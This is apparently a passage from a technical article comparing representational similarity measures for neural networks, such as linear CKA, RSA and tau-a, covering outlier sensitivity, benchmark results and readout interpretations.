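Suppose two systems respond to 100 stimuli. In both, the response to stimulus 1 lies far from the rest, and the responses to the other 99 are unrelated across the two systems. As the response to stimulus 1 moves farther away in both, it dominates both Gram matrices, and linear CKA approaches 1.

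Tau-a barely changes. Of the 4,950 distances, 99 involve stimulus 1. Once these exceed all the others in both systems, the systems agree on every comparison between one of the 99 and one of the remaining 4,851, which is 480,249 of the 12,248,775 comparisons. They agree on the rest as often as they disagree, so tau-a averages about 0.04 however far away stimulus 1 is.

If each system has 10 units with independent, normally distributed responses, the ratios of expected values for linear CKA are:

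| Distance of stimulus 1 from the mean response, relative to a typical stimulus | Linear CKA | Tau-a |
|---|---|---|
| typical | 0.09 | 0 |
| 5 times | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| 10 times | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| 20 times | 0.95 | 0.04 |

The whitened cosine equals linear CKA, so it has the same weakness. V gives less weight to a single stimulus moving away, but the weight is fixed, so a large enough distance still dominates. The plain cosine, the Pearson correlation and the whitened Pearson correlation also approach 1 as that distance grows.

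One extreme stimulus has little effect on debiased CKA, because the additive term for that stimulus accounts for most of its influence. Two extreme stimuli in the same direction have a much larger effect, because their additive terms predict a large distance between them when the actual distance is small, and both systems share this discrepancy. As the two stimuli move farther out together, debiased CKA also approaches 1, while tau-a averages about 0.08.

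Dominant stimuli occur in trained networks. Very wide or deep networks often show a "block structure", a long stretch of layers in which linear CKA is high between every pair. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) traces this to a few images with very large responses along the first principal component. These images point in the same direction but differ in size, so they are very similar to one another under a linear kernel, but far from every image, including each other, under a Gaussian kernel. Removing these images eliminated both the blocks and the differences between kernels.

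Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, found that the blocks also disappear from a ResNet-50 network if the kernel includes only each image's nearest neighbors. The original scores aren't wrong, since the layers do agree about which images are extreme, and an investigator may care about that. But a high score alone isn't enough to tell whether the layers also agree about the other images.

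### Benchmarks rank the scores differently

Two large studies compare CKA with RSA on trained networks, but neither isolates the effect of using ranks. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) tested 24 similarity measures on 14 architectures, covering image, language and graph networks. They designed six tests where they knew in advance which networks should be similar. For example, networks trained on correct labels should resemble each other more than they resemble networks trained on random labels.

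Averaged over the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. For images, the best measure was Jaccard similarity, which only asks which stimuli are each other's nearest neighbors. The results for one image network, ResNet18, show how much CKA and the benchmark's version of RSA can differ:

| Test | CKA | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| Lower similarity when accuracy differs more | 0.36 | 0.06 |
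| Lower similarity when predictions differ more | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Separate networks trained on different amounts of label noise | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Separate networks that rely on different shortcuts | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Separate networks trained with different image alterations | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Lower similarity between layers that are farther apart | 0.87 | 0.97 |

The first two rows and the last row are rank correlations. The others measure how well the score separates groups of networks, with 1 as the maximum. The two tests based on accuracy and predictions used only ten networks per dataset, so small differences on those tests mean little.

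Because of the identity, the CKA results also apply to the whitened cosine of squared Euclidean distances, which would get the same scores on every test. The identity does not cover other versions of RSA. Klabunde and colleagues define RSA by two choices, how to compare stimuli within a network and how to compare the resulting tables. If another version gets a different score, the difference could therefore come from the distances, the method of comparing tables or the lack of centering.

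Islam and colleagues repeated the benchmark with Gaussian versions of CKA and their own nearest-neighbor measure. CKA with a wide kernel again did best for language, while measures that emphasize nearby stimuli did better for images and graphs. This supports choosing a score to suit the kind of network and the question, though the benchmark covers only classification.

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, found much closer agreement. They tested how well each score separates 35 image networks into families with the same architecture and training method. They subtracted the average similarity between families from the average within families, then divided by the typical spread of the similarities. The result was 3.95 for RSA and 3.91 for linear CKA.

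Wu and colleagues link this to the equivalence between centered RSA and linear CKA. But their RSA uses correlation distances and an ordinary Pearson correlation, a combination the identity doesn't cover, so the agreement is an empirical result for these networks. It also concerns how well the scores separate families, which can be equal even if the scores differ.

### The size of the training set

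Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of networks on separate noisy samples from the same task. The two networks became more similar as the data became less noisy. But as the training set grew, their similarity rose, fell to a minimum near the point where a network can just fit all its training data, and then rose again.

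They measured similarity by how well nearest neighbors in one network predict neighbors in the other. For a simple linear network, their theory also gives a result for CKA. Each trained network represents its inputs along a single direction, so with many test stimuli, linear CKA is the square of the correlation ρ between the two representations. Let α be the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions, and let S be the ratio of signal variance to noise variance. Then

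$$\rho = \begin{cases}\dfrac{\alpha S}{S+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}, & \alpha<1,\\[2ex] \dfrac{S}{S+\frac{1}{\alpha-1}}, & \alpha>1.\end{cases}$$

With S = 10, linear CKA is about 0.28 at α = 0.7, approaches 0 near α = 1 and reaches 0.83 at α = 2. The whitened cosine follows the same curve. This effect is separate from the inflation caused by few test stimuli, and debiasing doesn't remove it because the networks have learned different representations. Umar and Laio avoided CKA for the nonlinear networks, so those results may not apply to it.

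### Different circuits with the same geometry

A high score can also hide differences in how individual units work. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits. In some of them, an extra training objective pushed each hidden unit to specialize in one digit. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. The researchers trained 20 networks of each kind and compared both groups with the ordinary networks:

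| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialized units |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Similarity in how units are organized | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on strongly blurred digits | 0.318 | 0.282 |

Bertram and colleagues measured how units are organized by treating each unit as a point, placed according to its responses, and comparing the shapes of the resulting clouds. RDMs instead treat stimuli as points and discard which unit produced which response. The CKA result therefore applies directly to the whitened cosine, and every other RDM comparator has the same limitation. The difference on blurred digits shows that similar geometry on one set of stimuli doesn't guarantee similar behavior on another.

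Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that such cases become rare when a task is hard enough. They consider two networks that solve a task with as few units as possible. They prove that if the task uses every unit, and a linear map plus a constant relates the networks in two adjacent layers, then individual units must also match. They conclude that the choice of metric matters little for hard tasks. Digit recognition is easy, so the experiment by Bertram and colleagues probably doesn't meet these conditions.

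Even when the theorem applies, it doesn't guarantee a high CKA. In networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, matched units can differ in scale. If two uncorrelated units have standard deviations of 1 and 1 in one network and 1 and 10 in the other, linear CKA is only 0.71. Because of the identity, the whitened cosine between the two networks' RDMs is also 0.71.

### Equivalent codes with different geometries

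Conversely, two systems can do the same job but have different RDMs. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, give an example with four neurons that represent a direction on a circle. Their preferred directions are 90° apart, and each neuron's response falls to zero as the stimulus moves 90° away from its preferred direction. Rotating all four preferred directions by the same angle gives an equally good code, because a linear readout with correspondingly adjusted weights can still recover any direction.

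Now suppose an experiment tests the directions 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. If the neurons prefer exactly these directions, each stimulus activates one neuron, and all six squared distances are 2. If the preferred directions lie halfway between the tested ones, each stimulus activates two neurons, and the squared distance between neighboring directions falls to 1. Linear CKA and the whitened cosine between the two codes are both $\sqrt{2/3}$, or about 0.82. Tau-a is 0, because all the distances in the first code's RDM are tied.

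A low score therefore doesn't prove that two systems differ in function. The equivalence holds for tasks that treat all directions alike, but not if some directions have a special meaning. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also found that continued training can make such a code drift, which changes its similarity matrix while the network performs the same function.

### CKA as agreement between readouts

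One interpretation of linear CKA doesn't depend on noise and explains why these codes get different scores. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, ask how similarly two systems would perform if a simple downstream unit read out the same information from each. Suppose this unit should produce the value $z_i$ for stimulus i. It adds up the system's centered responses X with weights w, chosen to maximize

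$$\frac1K z^\top Xw - \frac b2 \lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The first term rewards outputs that match the target z, and the second penalizes large weights. The best weights are $w = X^\top z/(Kb)$, so the output is proportional to

$$XX^\top z = Gz .$$

The agreement between the outputs of two systems is then proportional to $z^\top G_A G_B z$. If the target values are random, with equal variance and no correlation between stimuli, averaging over targets gives $\mathrm{tr}(G_AG_B)$, and normalizing this gives linear CKA. By the identity, the whitened cosine of squared Euclidean distances has the same interpretation.

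In the running example, every readout from system A is a multiple of (1, −1, 0) and every readout from system B is a multiple of (1, 1, −2). The two directions are perpendicular, so the score of 0 means that readouts from the two systems don't agree for any target.

The four-neuron codes also differ in this respect. A linear readout can be positive for 0° and 180° and negative for 90° and 270° if the neurons prefer those four directions, but not if their preferred directions lie halfway between them. The two codes are equivalent only if the task rotates with the neurons, but CKA compares readouts of the same target.

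This interpretation gives V's weights a meaning for noiseless networks, but it depends on the choice of penalty and targets. The penalty applies only to the size of the readout's weights, which favors directions in which responses vary strongly. If the penalty applies to the size of the output instead, the same derivation leads to canonical correlation. Random targets also make every labeling of the stimuli equally important, whereas most real tasks assign similar labels to similar stimuli. Harvey and colleagues show how to replace random targets with a chosen distribution of tasks, and how to find the tasks on which two systems agree most and least.

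The readouts also apply only to the tested stimuli. With 1,000 random units and 100 stimuli, each network can reproduce almost any labeling of those stimuli, so readouts from two unrelated networks agree closely and CKA is 0.91. The same readouts would be unrelated on new stimuli.
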